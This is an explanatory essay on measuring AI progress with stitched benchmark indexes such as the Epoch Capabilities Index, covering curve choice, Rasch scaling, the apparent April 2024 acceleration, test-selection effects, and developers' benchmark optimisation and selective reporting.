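With enough data, analysts can sometimes rule out a curve. Chess organisations switched from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. But the two curves differ most near 0% and 100%, where faulty questions and lucky guesses affect AI benchmark scores most.

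The table exaggerates the problem for a stitched index, because most models in the index also have mid-range scores on other tests, and the curves differ less in that range. Lewis considers the choice of curve a relatively minor issue. He is more worried by the assumption that all benchmarks have the same shape of curve and differ only in difficulty and slope.

Under that assumption, a rise from 27% to 50% must represent the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, whether the test covers chess, science or programming. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since benchmarks mix easy and hard questions in different proportions. If the curves of newer, harder benchmarks differ systematically from those of older ones, the spacing on the index will be systematically wrong too.

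### Mokken scaling

One way to avoid the assumption is to require only that scores never fall as capability rises. Methods that do this are called Mokken scaling. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, list it among the alternatives to ordinary IRT. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI benchmarks, checking how far results on one question rise with results on the others without assuming a particular curve.

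Such methods can detect bad questions and support a ranking, but they cannot measure the distances between models. If three models rank A, B and C from weakest to strongest, capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 fit that ranking as well as 1, 2 and 300, so the ranking cannot show whether the gain from B to C was larger than the gain from A to B.

The psychologist Joel Michell points out that perfect questions would have the same problem. Models above a question's difficulty would always get it right, and models below would always get it wrong. A model that passed ten questions would be better than one that passed nine, but the results wouldn't show how much harder the tenth question was than the ninth. The distances in an IRT scale come from models' inconsistency near the limit of their ability, so improving the questions until that inconsistency disappeared would leave only a ranking.

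Lewis has a partial reply to this. A question with a sharp threshold shows only whether a model is above or below it, while a question with a gradual curve can show how close the model is. Without that information, the scale might well be unable to measure distances between models. But the reply works only if the inconsistency in models' answers reflects their ability, not errors in the test.

### The Rasch model

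The Rasch model makes a stronger assumption than ordinary IRT, that all questions have the same slope. The chance of a right answer is then

logistic(ability − difficulty).

If the statistical model holds, a gain of one unit in ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7, on every question, however hard. The steps are therefore equal in a sense that one can check. Similarly, a fixed gain in a chess player's Elo rating multiplies their odds by the same factor against any opponent.

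The ECI does not have this property, because its benchmarks have different slopes. With the slopes quoted earlier, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. Lewis takes this as a sign that the benchmarks measure ability in different units.

Different slopes are not a serious problem in themselves, provided that the logistic curve is right for each test. On ARC-AGI, the odds rise by a factor of 8 when the index goes from 140 to 150 and again from 150 to 160. On WeirdML, they rise by a factor of 2.2 both times. The two steps are therefore equal on each test, although their size differs between tests.

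Lewis's deeper objection applies even to a perfect Rasch scale, which would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Those odds may not rise in step with ability at mathematics or programming. In chess, for example, the best engines never lose to people, so their odds of winning alone would make them infinitely better, but much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

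*Messier* (2026) fits a Rasch model to results from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. For the 74 models that also have an ECI score, the two scales had a rank correlation of 0.84. This is good evidence that both scales put models in roughly the right order, but it doesn't test the spacing between them, because *Messier* compares only the ranks, and fitting a Rasch model does not show that all the tasks have the same slope.

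Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, tries to build a scale whose unit does not come from test-takers. Models have to continue sequences that follow a hidden rule. A sequence's difficulty depends on how long a hint a small language model needs to continue it correctly and how many steps that model then takes. Difficulty is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the estimated search for the answer, so the scale has a natural unit and a true zero.

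Twelve models' abilities on this scale had a correlation of 0.76 with their ECI scores. Each additional bit multiplies search effort by the same factor, whereas a point on the ECI has no such fixed meaning. But the difficulties depend on the small reference model, and it is unclear whether ten more bits on sequence puzzles represent the same gain in general capability at both ends of the scale.

### Psychologists and schools have had the same problem

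Michell argues more broadly that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, assumes traits such as intelligence are quantities without testing whether they are. One person can have more musical talent than another even if there is no fact about how many units more. Hernández-Orallo describes the dispute over IRT scales as unresolved. Some researchers defend statements about odds, such as that one student's odds of answering a group of questions correctly are twice another's. Others reply that any order-preserving change to the ability scale gives an equally valid model.

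The closest precedent for the ECI is vertical scaling, in which examiners link tests for different school years to measure how much pupils learn. A seven-year-old and a fifteen-year-old can't usefully sit the same maths exam, so the scale depends on a chain of overlapping tests. According to Lewis, some linking methods make the scale shrink towards the higher grades and others make it expand, and there is little evidence as to which is right. Pupils' progress may therefore seem to level off or speed up depending on the method used.

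School test developers face almost the same problem as researchers deciding whether AI progress is slowing, but they have much better data. A test developer may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils. The ECI has dozens of benchmarks and about 200 models, most of which have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. AI researchers could eventually do better than examiners, since models don't get tired and can repeat a test from the same starting point. For now, the school results are a good reason to doubt small bends in the ECI.

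### What a refit could show

The most direct test so far is the refit mentioned earlier, in which a cut-off straight line matched the scores about as well as the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues found the same in cross-validation, when they predicted scores left out of the fit. Both results support Lewis, but they don't show whether the compute slope or the yearly trend would change if the straight line were used instead.

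Lewis concedes that the broad picture would probably be the same if the distances between scores were ignored. He found a correlation of about 0.97 between models' ECI scores and their ranks, so a chart of the ranks alone would look similar. He also accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power of 250. But he argues that being better than an absurd alternative does not justify using the ECI to make claims about rates.

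The correlation of 0.97 is less reassuring than it looks, because a high correlation across the whole scale can hide the kind of bend that matters for returns. The square numbers from 1 to 100, for example, have a correlation of 0.97 with their ranks, although each step is larger than the one before and the last is more than six times the first.

Commenters on the essay called for sensitivity tests, such as refitting the index with several common link functions to see whether the apparent speed-up of 2024 survives. Researchers could also use simulated data to test how much the curves would have to differ between benchmarks to create a false speed-up. If the 2024 speed-up disappeared under a slightly different curve, that would be strong evidence against it, but its survival would be weaker evidence in its favour because all the refits would still assume that every benchmark shares one curve.

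The same refits should include the compute slope within model families. If Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder showed shrinking steps under every plausible curve, the finding would at least not depend on choosing the logistic curve.

### Which claims about returns survive

Claims about how models rank do not require the index to have equal intervals. Larger models in a family usually score higher than smaller ones, and recent models score higher than older ones, on any rescaling of the ECI that preserves order. An ordinal scale would also show if new models trained with far more compute stopped beating their predecessors on tests where scores could still rise.

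Claims about the compute needed to reach a given level do not depend on equal steps on the index being equal steps in capability either. Ho and colleagues grouped models into narrow bands of capability and looked for later models that reached the same band with less compute. The estimated savings ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they consider the method unreliable because each band contains so few models. However, it requires only models of roughly equal capability, whereas their main estimate of sixfold also assumes that capability rises linearly with log compute.

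This suggests that a better way to compare returns between recipes is to measure how much more compute each needs to cover the same range of the index. Suppose an old recipe needs 10 times as much compute to reach GPT-4o's level as to reach GPT-4's, and a new recipe needs 30 times as much. Returns over that range have then fallen, however far apart the two levels are in capability. The comparison requires two model families that cover the same part of the scale, so it cannot show whether returns fall as a single family improves.

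Claims about large changes in the yearly trend are less secure but still have some value. If progress was in fact steady through 2024, an ECI point must represent only about half as much capability after the change as before it. Rescaling the index so that higher points represent less capability could remove the speed-up, but it would also make the diminishing returns in the model families look steeper. If higher points instead represented enough extra capability to remove those diminishing returns, the 2024 speed-up would look larger. It is therefore hard to dismiss both findings as distortions, unless the scale is distorted in opposite directions below and above about 130 points.

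A claim that compute brings constant, diminishing or increasing returns in capability can't be supported unless it names a unit. A developer can gain 9 ECI points with each tenfold increase in compute while the same models' time horizons quadruple, and nothing in the benchmark scores determines which is the real return. Naming the unit solves part of the problem, but someone deciding whether to pay for a larger training run might do better to estimate what customers would pay for the resulting model, since money has equal units and capability may not.

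Forecasters can also justify a scale by how well it predicts. If trends have stayed straight for years in ECI points but curved on other scales, extending the line in ECI points is a reasonable way to guess the next model's benchmark scores. But this does not show that the next 20 points will change what AI can do in the world as much as the last 20 did, and forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's depend on this being true.

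## How the choice of tests shapes the trend

The trend in a stitched index also depends on which tests go into it. Test makers want to distinguish between current models, so they design new tests around tasks the best models can almost do, often in skills that developers are already working on. The tests in an index therefore change along with the models, and a change in either can bend the trend.

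Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks strengthens this link. It says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and adds some older ones to widen the range of difficulty. Ho and colleagues give release dates for 39 benchmarks, one more than they used in their fit. Of these, 17 came out between 2016 and 2023, and the other 22 in or after April 2024, the month when Ho and colleagues find that AI progress sped up.

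### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues look for changes of pace by fitting a line with a single bend to the capabilities of record-setting models. They estimate the date of the bend from the data, and count an acceleration as detected if the line is at least twice as steep afterwards. In the real data, the bend falls in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 raw units (about 8 ECI points) per year before the bend and by 0.689 (about 16 points) per year after it. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just short of their threshold.

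The method was tested on simulated data to see how far it could be trusted. The simulated models improved at a steady rate until that rate suddenly doubled (or rose four- or eightfold), while 30 benchmarks got harder at a constant rate. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

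When the simulated models improved at a constant rate, the method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period covered. At the average false alarm rate, even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection should raise someone's estimate that one had occurred from 50% to only 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

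The simulations also leave out how test makers respond to new models. The simulated benchmarks get harder at the same rate whatever the models do, so the 38% figure covers only false alarms from random noise.

If a break of this size is real, and effective compute grew equally fast before and after April 2024, then each tenfold increase in effective compute brought almost twice as many index points after that date as before it. If the break is not real, returns may not have changed.

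### Checks on other measures

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI returned to the question with more data and estimated a 90% acceleration on the ECI, again dating the change to April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The analysis extends the index back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. An error in those early values would change the slope before the break, and therefore the size of the speed-up.

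Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* analyzes data from 2023 onward on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fits several kinds of curve to each measure and checks how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. The first three measures show strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML does not. Two separate straight lines, one for the earlier period and one for the later, describe those three best.

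Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models allows for a jump between them, which may explain why the ECI seems to bend too early. The bend comes in April 2024, but OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September. On Epoch AI's figures, the line for reasoning models starts above the line for non-reasoning models, and the two would cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards. A line with a single bend cannot jump, so it has to turn upwards early to reach the higher scores. An April bend is therefore compatible with a cause that arrived in September. Ho and colleagues add that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break, and that detecting them would need other methods.

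How much returns rose also depends on the measure. If effective compute kept growing at the same rate, each tenfold increase in compute brought 90% more index points after the break than before, but only 40% more doublings of the time horizon.

### Lewis's explanation

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that some or all of the 2024 speed-up may be due to the choice of tests. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the areas where these models do best. An index that includes many of these benchmarks will give more weight to the new models' strengths.

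As evidence, he compares the fitted slopes of old and new benchmarks. Benchmarks released in 2024 or later have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, so the same small gain in capability changes their scores more. When he turns off regularisation, the penalty that shrinks large parameter values, the ratio rises to about 2.

Steeper slopes on new tests do not distort the trend if the fit estimates them correctly. Suppose that models have two skills, knowledge and reasoning, and that older tests draw on both equally while newer tests draw only on reasoning. Each generation of models gains 0.5 units of knowledge and 1.5 of reasoning. Log-odds then rise by 1 per generation on the older tests and by 1.5 on the newer ones. The fit can estimate this ratio from models that take both kinds of test, so it gives the newer tests 1.5 times the slope, and the index keeps rising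 in a straight line, by 1 per generation, despite the change in tests.

The trouble starts when the models' mix of skills changes too. Suppose instead that early generations gain 1 unit of each skill and later generations gain 1 unit of knowledge and 2 of reasoning. The measured speed-up now depends on the tests:

| Tests used | Gain per early generation | Gain per later generation | Apparent speed-up |
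|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | 1 | 1 | none |
| Half knowledge, half reasoning | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning only | 1 | 2 | 2 times |

Reasoning does improve faster in this example. But the speedup in general capability has no single value until someone chooses how much weight to give each skill, and in practice the supply of new tests determines those weights.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. He concedes that the new tests may have steeper slopes and that the fit may have corrected for them, as in the first example. Older tests may also seem to have shallow slopes because most models in the data are recent and score near the top of those tests, where there is little to fit a curve to.

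Regularisation could create a false speed-up more directly. If the true slope of the new tests is twice that of the old ones, but the fit estimates it at only 1.5 times, capability gains measured on the new tests will be a third too large. Correcting for this would reduce a speed-up of 1.95 times to about 1.5. This correction is probably too large, because the regularisation penalty has little effect on a benchmark with many informative scores, and slopes estimated without it are noisier.

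An error of that size would still matter for estimates of algorithmic progress. The compute slope comes from Llama models below 130 points, while the recent trend lies above that level. If points above 130 were inflated by a third, the yearly gain of 14 points would equal only 10.5 points on the lower part of the scale. Compute grows fivefold a year and contributes 6.4 points, so better recipes would account for about 4 points a year instead of 7.6.

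### Do the other measures confirm the speed-up?

WeirdML is a single test, so adding new tests can't change the mix of skills it measures. It also has a low slope. If newer, steeper tests caused the speed-up, progress on WeirdML should be steady, and it is. Lewis treats it as something like a negative control, the part of an experiment where the suspected cause is absent. Several such tests would make the comparison more convincing, since progress on WeirdML might be steady only because its tasks benefit less from reasoning.

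The mathematics index shows a speed-up, but its tests also changed. MATH Level 5 is the only component that came out before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the later, harder tests. Lewis thinks the bend in this index looks smaller than the one in the ECI, which would fit a smaller change in slopes, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

He makes a similar argument about METR's time horizon. The easiest quarter or so of METR's tasks are mostly single steps in software work, from a set called SWAA. Most of the rest are longer tasks from a set called HCAST. Progress speeds up roughly when models finish SWAA and move into HCAST.

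A long task is roughly a chain of single steps, so a small improvement on each step can greatly improve the chance of completing the task. If each step succeeds or fails independently, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of 20-step tasks, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36%. The log-odds of success rise by 0.75 on a single step and by 1.40 on the whole task. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look almost twice as fast once long tasks dominate the measurement.

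Lewis supports this with an odd result for Claude Opus 4.6. Counting all the short tasks it failed as passes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, and the failures on short tasks make that curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% success at a shorter task length. This suggests that the two sets of tasks have different slopes and that a single curve fits neither well.

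Ho and colleagues cited METR's finding as consistent with their own, because METR saw the horizon's doubling time fall from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold speed-up. If Lewis is right, the two results share a flaw and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The case that returns to compute rose in 2024 would then depend mainly on what people know about reasoning models, not on how many measures agree.

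### Reasoning models as a known cause

What is known about reasoning models is fairly strong evidence that the models changed, not just the tests. Developers introduced a new training method in 2024, and every model that set a record after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data is a reasoning model. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Both kinds are on the same index, so a change in the tests alone should have sped up the gains for both. However, this comparison covers only a few months after the break in the trend.

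Even so, knowing the cause of the speed-up does not establish its size. The new tests may reward reasoning more than the old ones did, in which case non-reasoning models would benefit less from them. A real advance combined with this change in the tests would explain both the difference between the two lines and the steeper slopes.

A tilt towards reasoning might also be appropriate. Mathematics exams for seven-year-olds mostly test arithmetic, while those for fifteen-year-olds test more abstract reasoning, because being good at mathematics means different things at those ages. If reasoning likewise matters more as AI models become more capable, an index that gives it more weight at higher levels may be closer to what people want to measure. But a point gained in 2023 would then represent a different mixture of skills from a point gained in 2026, and that difference could cause a rise or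 fall in the points gained per tenfold increase in compute.

### Refitting the index with older tests

Researchers could separate the explanations by scoring each model only on tests released before it, since the makers of those tests could not have tuned them to that model or its successors. If the 2024 speed-up disappeared in such a refit, Lewis's account would be much stronger.

Nobody appears to have published a refit of the index using only earlier or only later groups of benchmarks. Lewis says he did not do this because removing data from an already sparse table adds noise. A real speed-up could disappear in that noise. He expects that restricting the tests in this way would weaken the speed-up only mildly, but he would not regard its survival as proof.

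In the closest existing check, Ho and colleagues removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitted the index each time. The median refit had capability rising by 0.54 raw units a year, compared with 0.55 using every benchmark, and 95% of the refits fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The overall trend therefore doesn't depend on a handful of tests. But random removal leaves roughly the same balance of old and new tests, and they checked only the overall trend, not the break.

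The spread across the refits still gives a rough idea of how much the choice of tests matters. For a fixed rate of growth in effective compute, the average gain per tenfold increase in the refits is up to about a fifth above or below the central value. The choice of tests could change an estimate for a shorter period much more, because that estimate would be based on fewer models and tests.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

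Changes in the mix of tests would matter less if all tests measured the same ability. Greg Burnham examined this in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using principal component analysis on almost the same data as the ECI. He found one dominant dimension, which roughly matches the capability that the ECI measures. It dominates because models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once.

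He calls the second component "Claudiness". According to Ho and colleagues' summary, models high on it are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Anthropic's Claude models. Together the two components explain most of the variation in scores.

The second component matters most in comparisons between developers. If Claude Fable 5 has the usual Claude profile, adding coding tests to the index would widen its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and adding vision tests would narrow it, with no change in either model's training compute. This is much less of a problem in comparisons within a family, because models from one developer that share a recipe probably have similar profiles.

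The number of underlying abilities researchers find also depends on which tests they include. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three abilities in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one. The blog cites this conflict as an example of what can go wrong when the tests don't cover most of the relevant abilities.

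### Four abilities and human test-takers

The four-axis index from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab covers AI models and nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly but score near chance on GPQA's science questions. Many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both patterns.

The Lab named each ability after the tests that depend on it most:

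| Ability | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA and FrontierMath | Above every group, with 85% to 95% probability |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Unknown, because leading models have not taken the main tests |

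The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. Part of that advantage may come from including people, whose strengths differ so much from those of models. The results are also somewhat unstable, since four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently even with the Lab's added assumptions.

The fourth ability is the most relevant to Lewis's argument. The eight benchmarks that define it best are old and nearly saturated, and their most recent results come from models released in mid-2024 or earlier. Doing well on old tests therefore seems to be partly a separate skill from doing well on new ones. The apparent difference could also be a statistical artefact, since the results for the two sets of tests come from largely different models.

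If the difference is real, it limits what we can infer about newer models from the compute slope. The slope comes from Llama families released in 2023 and 2024, whose scores probably depend heavily on older question-answering tests. The average gain of about 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute would then describe performance on that kind of test, and the gain on agentic work might be larger or smaller.

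### What model size improves

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested how much different abilities depend on model size. They used more than 4,000 openly available models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including GPQA, MATH Level 5 and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. They compared six possible structures, from a single general ability to an unrelated ability for each benchmark. They preferred a structure with a general factor that affects every question and a specific factor for each benchmark.

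They then measured how reliable the effect of size is in different settings, using

reliability = β²/(β² + variance of the slope).

Here β is the average gain for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, and the variance measures how much that gain differs between settings, such as benchmarks or the people who submitted the models. A value near 1 means that size has much the same effect in every setting, while a value of 0.5 means that the typical variation in the gain is as large as the average gain.

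The reliability was 0.53 for raw benchmark scores and 0.97 for the general factor. Hardy and colleagues caution that the two figures come from different statistical models and are not directly interchangeable. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that a trend line fitted to scores on one benchmark is a poor guide to the effect of model size in general.

Model size had little effect on most of the specific factors. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 and the MMLU-Pro factor by 0.52, while the factors for GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, changed by less than 0.1. Larger models still did better on those two tests, but nearly all of the gain came through the general factor.

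This result supports using a stitched index instead of single tests to study returns. It also shows that the choice of tests could change the measured returns, because an index with many knowledge tests would show larger gains from size than one with many reasoning tests. The study can't show whether the general factor changed between 2022 and 2026, since it covers only six benchmarks from one leaderboard. It also measures size by parameter count, so its slopes don't convert directly into gains per tenfold increase in training compute.

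### Optimising for known tests

Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. They can train a model for the skills or question formats in a particular test, and its score will then overstate its broader capability.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by dividing recent benchmarks into two groups: nine for which at least one of eight major developers had published a result, such as SWE-bench Verified, and ten for which none had, such as WeirdML and GeoBench. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group.

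On average, models scored 0.12 raw units (about 3 ECI points) higher on the benchmarks that developers had publicised than on the others. Ho and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the difference by dividing the benchmarks at random, and often found gaps as large (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37). They conclude that there is no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or selective reporting.

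With only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison could easily miss a real effect of a few points. It would also miss optimisation that raises scores on both groups, such as training on a wide range of coding tasks. Because it averages over models, it doesn't show whether the gap has grown over time.

A gap affects estimates of returns only if it differs between models, because a constant gap cancels out when one model's capability is subtracted from another's. If the 3-point gap had built up over two years, it would account for about a tenth of the yearly gain of 14 points. Within a model family, a developer that optimised only its largest model could make a tenfold increase in compute appear to add 12 points instead of 9.

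### Selective reporting

A developer can also raise a model's index value without changing the model, by publishing only its better results. Suppose a model's scores scatter around the index's predictions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about the typical error in the original fit, and its developer publishes only the half that are above the predictions. The published scores will be about 8 percentage points too high on average. On a test with WeirdML's slope and a score near 50%, that adds about 4 ECI points, equivalent to three to four months of progress at the recent rate.

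Epoch AI's own evaluations and the independent leaderboards it draws on reduce the effect of selective reporting. They do little to correct for models being optimised for particular tests, because a model trained for a test will also do well when Epoch AI runs it. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may overestimate some models for this reason. Ho and colleagues also left out software built around a model for one benchmark, such as the many agents for SWE-bench Verified, because its scores would misrepresent the model's general capability.

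The greatest risk in estimating returns to compute is that developers report results differently for large and small models. If a company published a long list of tests for its flagship but only a short, flattering list for a small model, the small model would look more capable than it is, and the estimated gain from extra compute would be too low. If only the flagship's list were flattering, the estimate would be too high.

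Epoch AI's own evaluations cover small models less completely because it tends to give priority to testing frontier models, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Yet the compute slope depends on comparing large models with small ones. If a small model has only four equally informative scores and one of them places it 12 points too low, its estimated capability falls by 3 points, about a third of the average gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Testing every size in a family on the same benchmarks, under the same conditions, would remove much of this error.
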